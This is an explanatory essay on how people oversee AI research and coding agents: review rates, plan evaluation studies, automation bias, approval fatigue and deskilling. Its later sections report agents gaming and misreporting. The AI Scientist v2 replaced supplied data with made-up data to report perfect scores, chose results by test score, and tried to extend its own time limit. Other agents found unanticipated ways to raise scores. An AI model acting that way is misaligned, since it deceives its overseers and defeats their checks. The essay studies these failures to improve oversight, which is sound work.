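How review changed depended on who submitted the code. The researchers separated out 42 accounts that had merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter, which they call "fleet operators". These accounts use automation tools, but not necessarily AI.

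| | Other accounts, AI traces | Other accounts, no AI traces | High-volume accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share with human review, early 2024 | none detected | 77–78% | 44–55% |
| Share with human review, June 2026 | 71% | 79% | 20% |
| The same, weighted by contributors | 78% | 78% | 44% |
| Comments per 1,000 lines, June 2026 | 1.44 | 1.82 | 0.80 |
| As a share of the early 2024 level | 36% | 46% | 20% |

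The early 2024 level in the last row is 3.96 comments per 1,000 lines, the rate for ordinary accounts before any AI traces appeared. High-volume accounts were already lower, at 1.4 to 2.2.

The second and third rows cover the same month but weight projects differently. The second counts every pull request equally, so the busiest projects dominate. By that measure, reviewers skipped AI-assisted changes more often than other changes and ignored four fifths of those from high-volume accounts. The third row calculates a rate for each project and gives more weight to projects with more core contributors. By that measure, the gap between AI-assisted and other changes disappears. The rate for high-volume accounts also returns to its early 2024 range, though that estimate is very uncertain. This suggests that the low rates come from a limited number of very busy projects, and that reviewers in general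 don't let AI-assisted code through without review. The busy projects still matter, because high-volume accounts' share of merged changes rose from 5% in early 2024 to 15% in the second quarter of 2026.

The evidence for the fall in comments is stronger. The fall appears for both AI-assisted and other changes, and it remains when only the 332 projects active throughout are counted. Among ordinary accounts without AI traces, people reviewed about the same share of changes as before but wrote less than half as many comments per line. This is roughly what one would expect if reviewers were keeping up the formality of review but giving each line less attention.

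However, much of the fall comes from changes getting larger. The study's monthly figures imply that reviewed changes without AI traces received about a quarter fewer comments each, down from about 1.45 in early 2024 to 1.10 in June 2026. Over the same period, their average size grew from about 370 lines to 600. AI-assisted changes were larger still, at about 770 lines, and also received about 1.1 comments each. Reviewers seem not to have left more comments on longer changes.

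In total, reviewers wrote about twice as many comments per month in June 2026 as in early 2024, partly because the sample contained more active projects by then. But they were reviewing nearly five times as many lines. If lines measure the need for oversight and comments measure its supply, the need grew faster than the supply.

Neither measure is very reliable. Code may need fewer comments because it contains fewer faults. AI tools may write more lines to do the same job, and the study also counts automatically generated files, which nobody is expected to read closely. Many projects now use AI reviewers, whose comments the study excludes, and these may catch small things that people used to point out. Reviewers may also discuss a change in chat or test it instead of leaving a comment. Bodkin and colleagues accept that a change in such measures doesn't prove poor comprehension and that steady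 measures don't prove good comprehension. They would use the figures to help decide where to examine people's understanding directly, in an oral audit.

There is some reason to think the decline matters. Bodkin and colleagues cite earlier research on three software projects, which found that participation in code review predicted how many defects were found after release. Settling the question for the projects in their own study would require a count of the defects that got through review, which the study doesn't have.

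Reviewing open-source code also differs from reviewing research plans at a leading company. A company can require its staff to review things, while open-source projects often rely on volunteers. Code review also happens after somebody has chosen the experiment and an agent has written the code for it.

### Hypotheses waiting for a test

Scientists outside the AI industry report a similar build-up earlier in the research cycle. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) combined a survey of scientists with records of how people use Google's Gemini models. The scientists said that AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week, and that they put most of it back into research.

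Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (*Scientific American*) that 41% of the 637 scientists in the survey said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research over the past two years. Among those who saved time with AI, 89% spent more than a tenth of it checking the output, and 46% spent more than a quarter, which is more than an hour and 45 minutes for someone who saved seven hours.

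These are the scientists' own estimates, and the online panels used to recruit them may have attracted frequent AI users. Most of the scientists did not report a growing backlog. Most of the authors, including all three who led the study, are affiliated with Google or Google DeepMind, which sell AI. But a company that sells AI has little reason to exaggerate the time its customers spend checking the output.

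A longer list of hypotheses is a problem only if they are worth testing. Codreanu told Gamble for *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (2026) that the study had not assessed the quality of the hypotheses, though he suspects many are plausible enough to consider. Plausible ideas are harder to review than bad ones, which a reviewer can reject quickly. Codreanu suggests AI could help by scoring hypotheses on feasibility, novelty and expected value, but somebody would have to decide how much each counts. An easy test of a minor idea may score as well as an expensive test of an important one.

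Most of these backlogs are probably due to shortages of equipment, materials or staff time, not to delays in approval. In one respect, that makes them safer than a queue of plans at an AI company. A biologist who can run only three of thirty possible experiments this year has a strong reason to think hard about which three, and reading the proposals takes little time compared with running the experiments.

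Research done entirely on computers has less of this natural brake. Codreanu notes that computational fields can go from hypothesis to result without leaving the digital environment, although they still need computing power and good data. If a small experiment costs a few dollars and takes twenty minutes of computing, it may be cheaper to run all thirty plans than to pay someone to read them. The person then has thirty sets of results to review instead of thirty plans. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls validating the coming wave of AI-generated ideas the biggest question that agents raise for policymakers and science funders.

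### When more output does not need more review

New plans often don't need separate reviews, although all of this arithmetic assumes they do. An agent might submit 60 plans, of which 45 are variations on three designs with different settings or model sizes. A team that reviews each design once has 18 things to read, which puts it back under its limit of 20. In the April experiment at Anthropic, agents did 800 hours of work, but the people in charge made only a few large decisions about the problem and how to score the answers.

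Lines of code are an even worse guide to the number of decisions. Renaming something is one decision but can change thousands of lines, and a one-line change can alter what a model learns. For this reason, Bodkin and colleagues define the unit for their proposed audits by its purpose and effect, so one "contribution" may include hundreds of agent runs.

Grouping work like this saves time only if the groups are right. Somebody has to confirm that the 45 plans grouped as variations belong together and that none of them uses a different test set. If the agent that wrote the plans also sorts them, the reviewer is trusting that agent to group them correctly. The agents in April also found ways to raise their score that nobody had anticipated, so approving the problem and the scoring method did not cover everything that needed a decision.

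Chan and colleagues offer a more optimistic comparison with programming languages. Modern languages let developers write far more complex software than they could by giving a processor its instructions one at a time, and the software still behaves more or less as they intend. Hardly anyone reads the machine code or needs to. Research agents could be a similar step, with people reviewing the intention and leaving the details alone. The comparison is weakest when the request is vague. A compiler translates precise instructions into machine code by fixed rules, but an agent given a two-line request has to decide what the person meant, and reviewers should check those decisions too.

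Agents also keep much better records than people. Chan and colleagues note that agents' extensive logs of their actions and intermediate reasoning can make their work easier to audit than a human's. Agents can also be monitored continuously, which few people would accept. A researcher who drops three failed runs from a paper may leave no sign of it, but an agent's log should show the runs. The biologists whose agent used one fly to represent the whole group found the shortcut because they could go back over the agent's steps.

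The five reviewers had one analysis to recheck. Reading the logs of the April experiment would take all of their review time for one day and a third of the next day's, even at only one minute per hour of agent work.

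## Whether a research plan can be judged before it is run

A plan is much quicker to read than the log of the resulting work. Rejecting a bad plan takes a few minutes and saves the resources the team would waste if it had to stop the experiment halfway. Reading plans therefore looks like the best use of scarce reviewers, if a careful reader can tell a good plan from a bad one.

In their primer on oversight for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh distinguish the goal a person sets, the plan an agent makes from it, and the agent's execution. They call the distance between the request and the result the goal-plan-execution gap. If the agent misunderstands the goal, its plan will address the wrong question, and a reader who knows the goal can catch that. But an agent can also depart from a good plan when it hits an error or a missing file, which a reviewer can't foresee from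 the approved text. In the fruit-fly laboratory, a plan to "compare the flies' average speeds" would have read the same whether the agent averaged all the flies or used only one.

Passi and Singh also distinguish a method from an agent's "working". A method is an agreed way of doing a task so that others can trust the result, while working is the steps an agent improvises to reach a goal. Someone who approves a plan has at best approved a method, without reviewing the steps the agent will improvise.

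### Ideas rated before and after anyone tried them

The most direct evidence comes from two Stanford studies of research on natural language processing (NLP), the part of AI that deals with text. In the first, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), 49 researchers each wrote one idea, and a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote ideas on the same topics. All the ideas concerned new ways of prompting language models, which are cheap to test. Each idea followed a template that included a step-by-step experiment plan and a fallback plan, and a language model rewrote them all in one style. Then 79 researchers, some of whom had also written ideas, scored them from 1 to 10 without knowing who or what had written them, spending an average of 32 minutes on each review.

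The reviewers rated the AI ideas as more novel than the human ones (5.64 against 4.84), but gave them nearly the same overall score (4.85 against 4.68). The human ideas may not have been the researchers' best, since 37 of the 49 writers came up with theirs on the spot.

The reviewers also disagreed a great deal. Si and colleagues split each idea's reviewers into two groups, used one group's scores to pick out the top and bottom quarters of ideas, and checked whether the other group agreed. It agreed 56% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The same measure gives 66% and 72% for two large AI conferences, where reviewers can see the results. Reviewers' overall scores correlated strongly with how exciting they found an idea (0.85) and barely with how feasible they thought it was (0.10).

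In the follow-up study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out ideas from the first study, 24 from the AI system and 19 from people. They assigned the ideas at random within each researcher's preferred topics. Each researcher spent an average of 103 hours on the project and wrote a short paper. They could change details such as the dataset, but had to declare every change and leave the core method alone. A panel of 58 reviewers then scored the finished projects, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

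| Average score (1–10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on all four measures before anyone ran them, and lower on all four afterwards. When each idea is counted once, the final difference could be due to chance, so the study doesn't establish that the human ideas were better. But the AI ideas' scores fell further than the human ideas' scores, and that difference is unlikely to be due to chance. A manager who had chosen projects by their initial scores would have favoured the AI ideas without getting better results.

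Reviewers who saw only the ideas often assumed that the method would work and scored the paper they imagined. Once reviewers had results, they also noticed missing comparisons with existing methods, high computing costs and non-standard ways of measuring success. Some of these weaknesses should have been visible from the start, since a reviewer can check a list of planned experiments for missing comparisons. So part of the problem may be how reviewers read plans, which would be easier to fix than a lack of information.

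One AI idea was praised for including a plan to have native speakers of several languages judge the results. The researcher who carried it out used a language model as the judge instead, to save time and money, and a reviewer then criticised the lack of human judges. Human evaluation was replaced in this way for six of the AI ideas and none of the human ideas. Leaving those six out didn't change the main finding.

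The system that wrote these ideas is more than two years old, so the fall in scores may be very different for current models. Prompting is also only a small part of AI research. The overall score for human ideas fell too, so the second panel may have been harsher.

Even a weak review can be worthwhile when research takes this much work. Carrying out an idea took about 190 times as long as reading it, so a half-hour review would save time overall if it stopped one useless project in 190 and no good ones. This advantage shrinks when agents can run a small experiment for less than the review costs. It remains for large training runs, but this calculation doesn't apply to experiments that could do harm.

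### Predicting which idea will work

Scoring a research plan out of ten is partly a matter of taste. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) set a task with a right answer. They took pairs of competing methods from published papers, removed the results, and asked which method did better on more of the paper's tests.

Wen and colleagues recruited 25 NLP researchers, five for each of five topics, to judge 45 pairs. The majority vote of the five was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), which is no better than guessing. The best researchers on each topic scored a combined 60%, but Wen and colleagues chose them by their scores on these same pairs. If five people guessed independently on nine pairs, the highest score would average about 69%, so the 60% is no evidence of skill.

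Their AI system, which combined a version of GPT-4.1 further trained on 6,000 older pairs with a tool that searched for related papers, did better. It was right on 29 of the 45 pairs (64.4%) and on 77% of a full test set of 1,585 pairs from several fields of AI. Without the extra training, leading models of the time did about as well as guessing. The descriptions must therefore contain some information about which method will win, even if experts who spent an average of nine minutes on a pair couldn't extract it. The experts often chose wrongly when the more mathematical method was the worse one.

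The result is weaker for new ideas. The system was right on 21 of 33 comparisons (63.6%) drawn from the unpublished Stanford projects, and random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve. A queue of plans may also differ from a test set built from published papers, because it contains many ideas that would never reach publication. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that small, specially trained models can match or beat leading ones at a similar task, but it doesn't yet show that they help anyone shortlist ideas.

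Forecasting success is also only part of reviewing a plan. An experiment may get strong results because its test questions were in the training data, and a well-designed experiment is still good if the idea it tests fails. The experts' poor forecasts suggest that reviewers should be wary of refusing a sound plan because they doubt the idea will work, but they don't show that the experts would have missed a contaminated test set.

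### What Anthropic's test of next steps can show

Claude Mythos Preview scored 64% in Anthropic's comparison of next research steps, but only on cases where the researcher had taken a detour. Many reasonable alternatives will look better than a detour, including some that a mediocre researcher would suggest, so the score is weak evidence that a model can judge plans better than a researcher. Where the researcher had made a strong move, the models won only about 20% of the time.

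Neither figure gives the result for an ordinary working day. If every moment belonged to one group or the other, and d were the share of detours, the model would win

0.64 × d + 0.20 × (1 − d)

of the comparisons. If researchers go astray at one moment in ten, the model wins about 24%, and it wins more than half only if they go astray at more than 68%. Most real moments are probably somewhere between a clear mistake and a strong move, so these are illustrations and not estimates.

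The judge also knew where the researcher's choice had led, but nobody had tried the model's suggestion. At the detours, the judge was comparing a known disappointment with an untested idea, the kind of comparison in which the Stanford AI ideas looked best. At the strong moments, hindsight favoured the researcher instead.

A model with this record could still give a useful second opinion when a project is stuck. But a reviewer who always followed its advice would do badly, because nobody knows at the time which moments are the detours.

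### Plans that read well

*AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI plans on more equal terms. Experts conceived eight projects, and for every project a human researcher and three AI models (ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek, in their mid-2025 versions) each wrote a one-page plan from the same title, background and goal. Four senior researchers scored all 32 plans out of 5 without knowing who had written them.

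Human reviewers gave the human plans an average of 3.52 and the AI plans 3.51. The AI plans did worst on feasibility, timeline and awareness of risk, at 3.24, but the human plans did little better there, at 3.31. Two AI reviewers, however, scored the AI plans about a point higher than the human ones.

The overall result was nearly a tie, but projects differed widely. The human reviewers preferred the human plan in five of the eight projects, and the AI plans had their largest lead where the human plan was unusually thin. Liu and colleagues report a correlation of −0.95 between the human plan's score and the AI plans' lead over it. Much of this correlation is arithmetic, because the lead is the AI plans' score minus the human plan's score, so a lower human score automatically increases the lead.

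The scores show that AI can write a page that experienced scientists rate as highly as a colleague's, which the first Stanford study had also found for NLP. They can't show which of the 32 plans would have worked, because nobody carried them out as part of the comparison. If anything, equal scores are a reason for caution, since the AI ideas at Stanford scored at least as well as the human ones at first, but lower once people had tried them.

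In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) followed plans through to the end, though for everyday tasks. In their study, 248 people supervised an agent based on GPT-3.5 as it booked flights, paid a credit card bill and did similar jobs in a simulation. Three of the agent's six initial plans were sound and three were flawed. Some participants could edit the plan, some could step in while the agent carried it out, some could do both, and the rest could do neither.

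Participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce the right outcome. Those who could not change the plans trusted sound and flawed ones equally often, 87% of the time when averaged over the tasks. By the counterfactual test, their approval was a rubber stamp. The comparison is imperfect because the sound and flawed plans belonged to different tasks, and the participants were members of the public rather than researchers. But the flawed plans were for the tasks that people in a pilot study had considered riskier, where one would hope for more suspicion.

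One of the flaws shows why the text was so convincing. The user wanted to buy 10,000 euros and then sell 5,000 dollars, and the plan put both transactions in a single step. This reads well in English, but the agent could perform only one action per step, so it dropped one of the transactions. A tutorial had explained the rule, but only about one in eight of the people who could edit the plan got the right result, and none of those who couldn't edit it did.

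Letting people edit the plans slightly lowered their average quality. Participants improved the currency plan a little but damaged plans that had been correct. Stepping in during execution helped more in one case, a trip to Japan. The plan was sound, but the agent tended to pick an itinerary that conflicted with the request. When people could correct the agent along the way, the success rate rose from about 5% to 22%.

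Plan quality did not reliably predict the outcome. Of 717 tasks with a top-rated plan, 235 still ended in the wrong result, usually because the agent filled in a wrong detail or failed to produce a usable action. Plans with moderate faults led to the right result 59% of the time. Current agents are much better than GPT-3.5 at carrying out instructions, so they should fail less than a third of the time on tasks this simple. But research plans leave far more for the agent to decide.

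### Flaws that only the records reveal

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, looked for flaws in work by Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that automate research from idea to finished paper. They invented a task that the underlying models could not have seen, which was to work out the hidden rule that sorted strings of coloured shapes. The new task let them control the difficulty and isolate four kinds of flaw: choosing unsuitable test sets, letting test data leak into training, reporting misleading measures, and selecting results after seeing them.

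Some flaws were already present in the plan. When The AI Scientist v2 could see the best known score on each of 20 test sets, 47% of its choices came from the easiest of five difficulty levels, compared with 18% when it couldn't. It made these choices in its idea file, before running anything. Agent Laboratory usually took the first four test sets on the list, however the list was ordered. In either case, a reviewer could have seen which sets were chosen, but would have had to ask why the system chose them.

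Other problems arose only during execution. To check whether either system trained on the test data, the researchers deliberately mislabelled 20% or 30% of the test examples, so that a method without access to those labels should score no higher than about 80% or 70%. Neither system trained on the test data, but in three of its 20 runs The AI Scientist v2 reported a perfect score because it had replaced the supplied data with a smaller sample or with data it had made up. Some of the finished papers did not mention this. Reviewing the plan beforehand would not have revealed the problem if the plan said the supplied data would be used.

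Another hidden problem was how the systems selected results. Researchers normally use training and validation data to choose between versions of a method, and save the test data for one final check. Luo and colleagues gave each system five candidate experiments and reversed their test scores, so that the candidate with the worst training and validation results had the best test result. The AI Scientist v2 never picked that candidate when the scores agreed, but picked it 49% of the time after the reversal. Agent Laboratory's rate rose from 1% to 10%. Choosing by test results makes a method look better than it is, and the final paper need not mention the rejected candidates.

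The researchers then tested how well an auditor could detect each flaw, first from the paper alone and then with the logs and code as well. For each flaw, they assembled 200 projects, half of which had the flaw.

| Flaw | Correct verdicts, paper alone | Correct verdicts, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable test sets | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Leaked test data | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misleading measures | 49.0% | 73.5% |
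| Selecting results afterwards | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% |

With only the paper, the auditor did about as well as someone guessing. The records made a large difference for every flaw, most of all for leaked data, which an auditor can look for directly in the code.

The auditor was a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the figures don't measure how well people would do. The researchers planted some of the flaws, including leaked data, by editing the code and logs of existing projects. Planted flaws may be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

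Even with the records, the auditor flagged 30% of the sound projects, along with 78% of the flawed ones. Among 1,000 projects of which 20 are flawed, it would flag about 16 flawed projects and 294 sound ones, so a person would have to review about twenty flagged projects to find each flawed one.

### What a reviewable plan contains

Even a good plan can be executed badly. The plan can make this easier to recognise, but only if it commits the agent to things that somebody can later compare with the records.

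The most useful commitment in a plan is a prediction that could turn out to be wrong. "The method will improve accuracy" is almost impossible to refute, because some measure on some test set will probably go up. A reviewer can better assess a specific prediction, such as "the method will beat the strongest existing one by at least two points on these three test sets, averaged over five runs". The plan should also say why the test sets and the measure suit the question, and what result would lead the team to drop the idea. Reviewers at Stanford tended to overlook these details until they saw the finished experiments.

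The plan should fix how many attempts the agent may make and how it will choose the one to report. Suppose a useless method has a 5% chance of looking successful by luck. If an agent tries k such methods independently, the chance that at least one looks successful is

1 − 0.95^k

If there is no real effect, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% significance level is 5% for one attempt, 40% for ten independent attempts, 64% for twenty and over 99% for a hundred. A person might give up after ten, but an agent can make a hundred attempts overnight and report the best. If the plan allows a hundred attempts, it should require a stricter threshold or a final test on data the agent hasn't used.

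A stopping rule is part of the same commitment. Without one, an agent can keep running experiments until the results look good, which has much the same effect as trying many methods. The rule could be a number of runs, a budget or a date, and it should cover failure as well as success. The AI Scientist's attempt to extend its own time limit shows why the agent must not be able to change the rule.

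Some research is too open-ended for anyone to write down all its predictions at the start. *Human-Guided Agentic Research*, a research agenda for AI safety, contrasts work toward a fixed destination with work in a promising direction, which often has no clear stopping condition. The second type branches, and one unnoticed error can spoil every line of work that builds on it. A plan could still cover the first stage and set a budget for it. The agent would then have to list which paths it took, which it abandoned, and why before it received more budget.

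Agents also need some freedom to depart from a plan, since no plan anticipates everything. The rule in the second Stanford study is a good model. The people carrying out the ideas could adjust details but not the core method, and they had to declare every change. They made about three changes per project, few enough for a reviewer to read. A similar rule would have forbidden The AI Scientist v2 to swap its data without disclosing the change.

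Such a rule depends on the reviewer having access to the code, the data actually used and the logs of every run, including failed runs, all stored where the agent can't edit them. If the plan names the data, the measure and the number of attempts, the reviewer can check those points in the logs without reading everything, and a simple program can check some of them.

None of these experiments tested whether plans written this way lead to better approval decisions. The Stanford template already asked for detailed steps and a fallback plan, and reviewers still overrated the AI ideas, so a longer form won't be enough by itself. An agent can also fill in every heading fluently and still make a prediction so modest that it could hardly fail, so the reviewer still has to ask whether the predicted result would be surprising if the idea were wrong.

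## What happens to the reviewer's attention and skill

To ask whether a predicted result would be surprising, a reviewer has to doubt the plan, have the energy to think about it, and know the field. Regular work with AI systems can wear down all three. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it, can reduce doubt. Approval fatigue, the decline in attention from granting many routine requests, can reduce the energy to think. Deskilling, the loss of an ability through lack of practice, can weaken knowledge of the field.

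Automation bias, fatigue and loss of skill are distinct problems, though people often treat them as one because each can end with a reviewer approving a flawed plan. A rested expert can show automation bias, a tired reviewer can distrust an agent and still click "approve", and a deskilled reviewer may be alert and suspicious but unable to find the fault. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists the three as separate mechanisms and warns that they can take hold long before anything visibly fails. Automation bias can affect a single decision, fatigue builds up over a session, and skills fade over months or years, so rest would help only with fatigue.

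### Trusting the machine too much

When an agent has a good record, its reviewer has good reason to expect the next plan to be good too. Suppose 95% of an agent's plans are sound, and a reviewer working alone would judge 80% of plans correctly. If she accepts every plan, she will be right 95% of the time, so deferring to the agent makes sense if she only wants to be right as often as possible. But the company pays her to catch the other 5%, and she will catch none of them if she always defers.

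According to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, the clearest measurement of this in experts comes from an experiment on mammograms by Dratsch and colleagues (2023). Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each to a standard category. With each mammogram they saw a suggestion that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had supplied it themselves. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

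| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The table compares wrong advice with right advice rather than no advice, so part of each gap comes from the help that right advice gave. The suggestions were wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers. The experiment therefore shows that experts are susceptible to wrong advice, but it can't show how often such advice misleads them in a clinic. Rarer errors might be harder to catch, because readers would have less reason to expect one. Passi and Singh argue that, for this reason, highly reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones.

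Experience helped in that experiment, and it may sometimes protect people completely. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers gave the all-clear in 63% of readings without AI but only 23% with it. Very experienced readers gave it in 63% of readings both times. Each percentage comes from just 30 readings, so this is weak evidence that experts are immune.

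An AI system can also mislead people by flagging nothing. Sánchez describes a study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases, chosen to include many that the AI got wrong. On the cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without AI and 39% with it. A research plan that lists its own risks could similarly draw the reviewer's attention to those risks and away from any that the agent left out, such as a contaminated test set.

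In a case closer to plan review, Mitchell and colleagues report that experienced developers supervising coding agents treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Mitchell and colleagues also note that experts rely on AI too much especially when a task is slightly outside their expertise, such as when a good programmer works in an unfamiliar language.

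Some of this also happens with human advice. In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, researchers gave physicians the same wrong advice but attributed it either to an AI system or to a human expert. The advice harmed their accuracy about equally in both cases. A reviewer who approves an agent's plan without checking it carefully might do the same with a respected colleague's plan, though no colleague could submit 200 plans a day.

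People can also ignore good advice, so reviewers may not always defer to AI. In one trial, 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases, half of them with access to GPT-4. The median score was 76% with access and 74% without, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Nobody measured why the physicians gained so little, but they may have asked poor questions or rejected correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

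The evidence that warning people about AI errors helps is poor. In one randomised trial, 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI still reasoned less accurately when a language model's suggestions contained deliberate errors. Sánchez points out that the trial had no untrained group, so the course may have reduced the effect without eliminating it.

Accountability has better support. Bodkin and colleagues cite experiments by Mosier and colleagues (1996), who found that people who saw themselves as accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. Putting a reviewer's name on an approval form may not create that sense of accountability, particularly if the reviewer signs hundreds of forms a month and has never had to explain one. Bodkin and colleagues expect their proposed oral audits to make researchers check more, but this is a prediction from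 the earlier experiments, not a result.

### Tiring of routine requests

A reviewer's main task is to read the plan, whereas people who work with an agent usually have another job, which the agent's requests interrupt. Mitchell and colleagues explain the resulting fatigue by distinguishing fast, automatic thinking from slow, deliberate thinking. People make routine decisions with the fast kind and don't easily switch to the slow kind in the middle of a task. If the hundredth request looks like the previous 99, people respond the same way, even if it is dangerous.

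The best data on this come from Claude Code, which used to ask users by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these permission requests. Most requests were probably harmless, so we can't tell from this figure alone whether anyone was reading them. To find out, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about permission requests.

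Reviewers refused a dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 cases (13.6%). The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Users approved 97% of ordinary requests in real work, and testers approved 86% of dangerous ones. After 50 requests, testers approved about 95% of the dangerous ones, so approval was close to a rubber stamp and gave almost no evidence that a command was safe. The comparison is rough because the rates for ordinary and dangerous requests come from different groups of people.

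Fatigue within a session explains little of the failure, however. If all the testers had stayed as alert as they were at the start, they would have caught about 179 dangerous commands instead of 143, and would still have missed 874. Many may have already had the habit of clicking "yes" from their own work. Others may have trusted the agent, failed to understand the command, or not cared much about damage to a test environment that wasn't theirs. Breaks and shorter sessions would do little about any of these problems. Fatigue may also explain only part of the decline within a session, since the people who get through 50 requests may be those who read them least.

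Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most of the requests with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands, so it had a reason to choose a test on which people did badly. But outsiders also find it plausible that people click through such requests. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison accepts that "confirmation fatigue is real", but points out that the automatic check still lets 11% of the commands through.

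Users responded very differently to plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude Code presented for approval. This is encouraging for anyone who wants plan review to remain meaningful, because it shows that the same people, using the same product, don't accept everything it proposes. Plans arrive less often than permission requests, and they describe how the agent will do the job, which users care about.

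Like any approval rate, the 39% doesn't show whether users rejected the right plans. A user may reject a sound plan because they have changed their mind about what they want, or correct a plan's style and then approve it with a hidden flaw. Coding plans are also shorter and easier to judge than most research plans. If the number of plans rose to dozens an hour, users might begin to treat them like permission requests.

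Tired users also remove the requests altogether. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that let some commands run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. The payroll company Gusto, a customer, told Anthropic that fatigue from the requests had been pushing its engineers to bypass the checks entirely. If an approval point annoys people enough, they may therefore remove it, and their company may not notice.

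For these reasons, asking for more approvals can make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues this with a model in which each request uses up some of the reviewer's attention. In a simple version with invented numbers, an agent takes 100 actions, two of them dangerous. A filter picks out the ten riskiest-looking actions, which include 1.5 of the dangerous ones on average, and a fresh reviewer catches 80% of those, or 1.2. If the agent asks about all 100 actions, the reviewer sees both dangerous ones but is tired and catches only 20% of them, or 0.4. Asking about everything is better only if the reviewer can keep catching more than 60% of the dangerous actions.

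The paper's results also come from modelling rather than from observing people. They depend on how quickly attention falls and just as much on the filter, since a reviewer can't catch anything the filter leaves out.

Mitchell and colleagues add that reviewers' fatigue could reinforce itself. Developers often train agents on people's reactions. If a developer counts every approval as a success, the agent may learn to write confident, easily skimmed plans, because tired reviewers approve them. The paper presents this as a risk and doesn't show that any current agent has changed in this way.

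### Watching instead of approving

People who stop approving every step may have found a better use for their attention. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and that share rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work between a user's messages), compared with 5% for people who had used it about ten times.

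Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users check each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. A good manager treats a competent employee the same way. The experienced users' approach also suits work in which mistakes are easy to reverse, and Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents take through its developer interface are irreversible.

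The Decoder played down the rise in interruptions, reporting that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason and found that users were supplying missing technical context or corrections in 32% of them. In another 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. If experienced users interrupt for the same mix of reasons, they correct the agent or add context in only about 3% of turns.

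Some of the increase in interruptions probably results from turning approvals off. A user who approves every action can stop the agent by refusing one, but a user who has turned approvals off can stop it only by interrupting. So interruptions may replace refusals without adding any oversight. The study also compares different people rather than following the same ones over time. It covers only users who joined after 19 September 2025 and appeared in February 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. People who distrusted the agent are unlikely to have used it that much.

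Whether watching an agent works also depends on how long it runs. Half of Claude Code's turns finished within about 45 seconds, and most people can pay attention for that long. The longest 0.1% ran for more than 45 minutes. The self-driving vehicle company Nuro uses Claude Code for research agents that work overnight to improve evaluation scores and hand over finished code for review in the morning. Nobody is awake to interrupt them, so people review only the plan beforehand and the result afterward.

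People also seem to be less involved in harder work. In Anthropic's data, 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks had some form of human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that experienced users may bring more of the complex tasks. Both explanations are reasonable, but in either case people watch least closely where mistakes are hardest to spot.

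The strategy is therefore sensible for short, reversible tasks with an attentive user. It also depends on the user recognising problems, which takes skill as well as attention.

### Losing the skill to check

In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation leaves people with the hardest part of a job while taking away the practice they need to do it. In Mitchell and colleagues' summary, the more an automated system can do, the more its operator's skill and awareness decline, so the operator is least prepared when an intervention matters most. They extend this irony to agents in the phrase "oversight degrades the overseer".

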